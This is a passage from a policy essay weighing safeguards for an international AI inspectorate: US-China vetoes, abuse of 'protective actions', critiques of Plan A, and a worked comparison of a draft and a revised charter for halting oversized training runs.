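Requiring consensus protects the director-general from the kind of campaign that removed Bustani, since neither the United States nor China could dismiss the director-general alone. But challenge inspections also require consensus, including the consent of the accused government, so either country could block an inspection of itself. In another version of the draft, a majority of a 15-member council can approve an inspection. That would remove the veto but probably make the two governments less willing to sign.

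The draft protects other countries less well. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. If Brazil objected, the council would hear the dispute. The two powers might watch each other closely and still collude to hold everyone else back. The agency would also have to give both of them unfiltered information, whereas UNMOVIC's rule was that intelligence should flow only into the inspecting body.

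The most dangerous power in the draft is "protective actions", which allow any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project to attack it. One government could therefore detect a suspected violation, judge it and punish it. The draft requires attacks to be necessary and proportionate, and lets other members complain about misuse. But a complaint cannot reverse the damage from an attack, and if the United States or China were the attacker, that country would help judge the complaint against itself.

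Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their system, but argue that the current race is worse because it could give one to ten people control of superintelligence. This is a good reason to have some agreement, but not to let two governments control it. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards, and a negotiator could ask for more of each.

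Plan A would spread AI more widely. Astral Codex Ten reports a forecast that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. But the plan has hardly any procedure for settling disputes between governments. The LessWrong critique cites a case where a training method is effectively banned because most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better structure, but that even muddling through would be better than the present situation.

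In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman rejects the claim that Plan A does not depend on trust. The parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware, the standards of evidence and whoever settled disputes. The plan also calls for new data centres to be easy to destroy, because the world's stock of chips might grow tenfold or a hundredfold during the agreement, and a renewed race would then go faster than the original one. That reasoning is sound, but making data centres easy to destroy also makes a false accusation far more damaging.

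*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes having national regulators supervise companies and an international agency monitor and certify the regulators. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The agency might need to see fewer company secrets than one that inspected companies directly, but a biased refusal to certify a country could cripple its AI industry, so the right to appeal would matter even more.

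### Checking an imagined inspectorate

Suppose 30 countries, including the United States and China, plan an inspectorate to enforce a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP. The table compares the first draft of the inspectorate's charter with the safeguards and lists suggested changes.

| Question | First draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mandate narrow? | Inspectors may investigate "AI risks" | They may investigate only breaches of the training limit and the rules for checking it |
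| Does it collect too much? | It copies all logs and keeps them forever | It keeps hashes and test results, and deletes them after three years unless there is a dispute |
| Can one member dominate it? | Two members pay 70 per cent and lend half the staff | No member pays over 20 per cent; staff have the inspectorate's own contracts |
| Are teams mixed? | The director chooses freely | At least three nationalities, never all from one alliance |
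| Can a country refuse inspectors? | Yes, at any time | Up to ten names a year, but none after notice of a visit |
| Do leaks have consequences? | Dismissal | Prosecution after a waiver of immunity, with protection for reporting abuse |
| Do outsiders audit it? | Accounts only | Accounts, equipment and random inspection files |
| Can staff dissent? | Only to their manager | They can attach a dissent to the report, and an independent panel reviews it |
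| Can a country appeal? | No | Yes, to a panel that rules within 14 days while monitoring continues |
| Are detection, judgement and enforcement separate? | The director does all three | Inspectors report, a council judges, and separate keyholders control the chips |
| Who can stop chips? | The director | Three of five keyholders, at one site, for up to 72 hours; a longer stop needs a council finding and four keys |
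| Do its powers end? | No | Intrusive powers lapse after five years unless two-thirds of members renew them; exit takes a year's notice |

Suppose the keyholders are the United States, China, India, Brazil and Switzerland, and American intelligence reports a forbidden training run at a Chinese site with 100,000 H100s. The run could reach the limit in about 36 hours. Under the first draft, the director could stop the site immediately, even if the report was false. Under the revised charter, the United States would first have to persuade two other keyholders. If that took 24 hours, the run would be about two-thirds of the way to the limit.

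A mixed team would then have 72 hours to inspect the site before the chips restarted automatically. If the team found nothing, the owner would lose up to three days' work, and the inspectorate could pay compensation. If it found a violation, the council could vote on a longer stop. That would still need four keys, so China and one other keyholder could block it. If Brazil and India later became close American allies, Washington might be able to count on three keys and pause Chinese sites almost at will, so the members would have to choose new keyholders.
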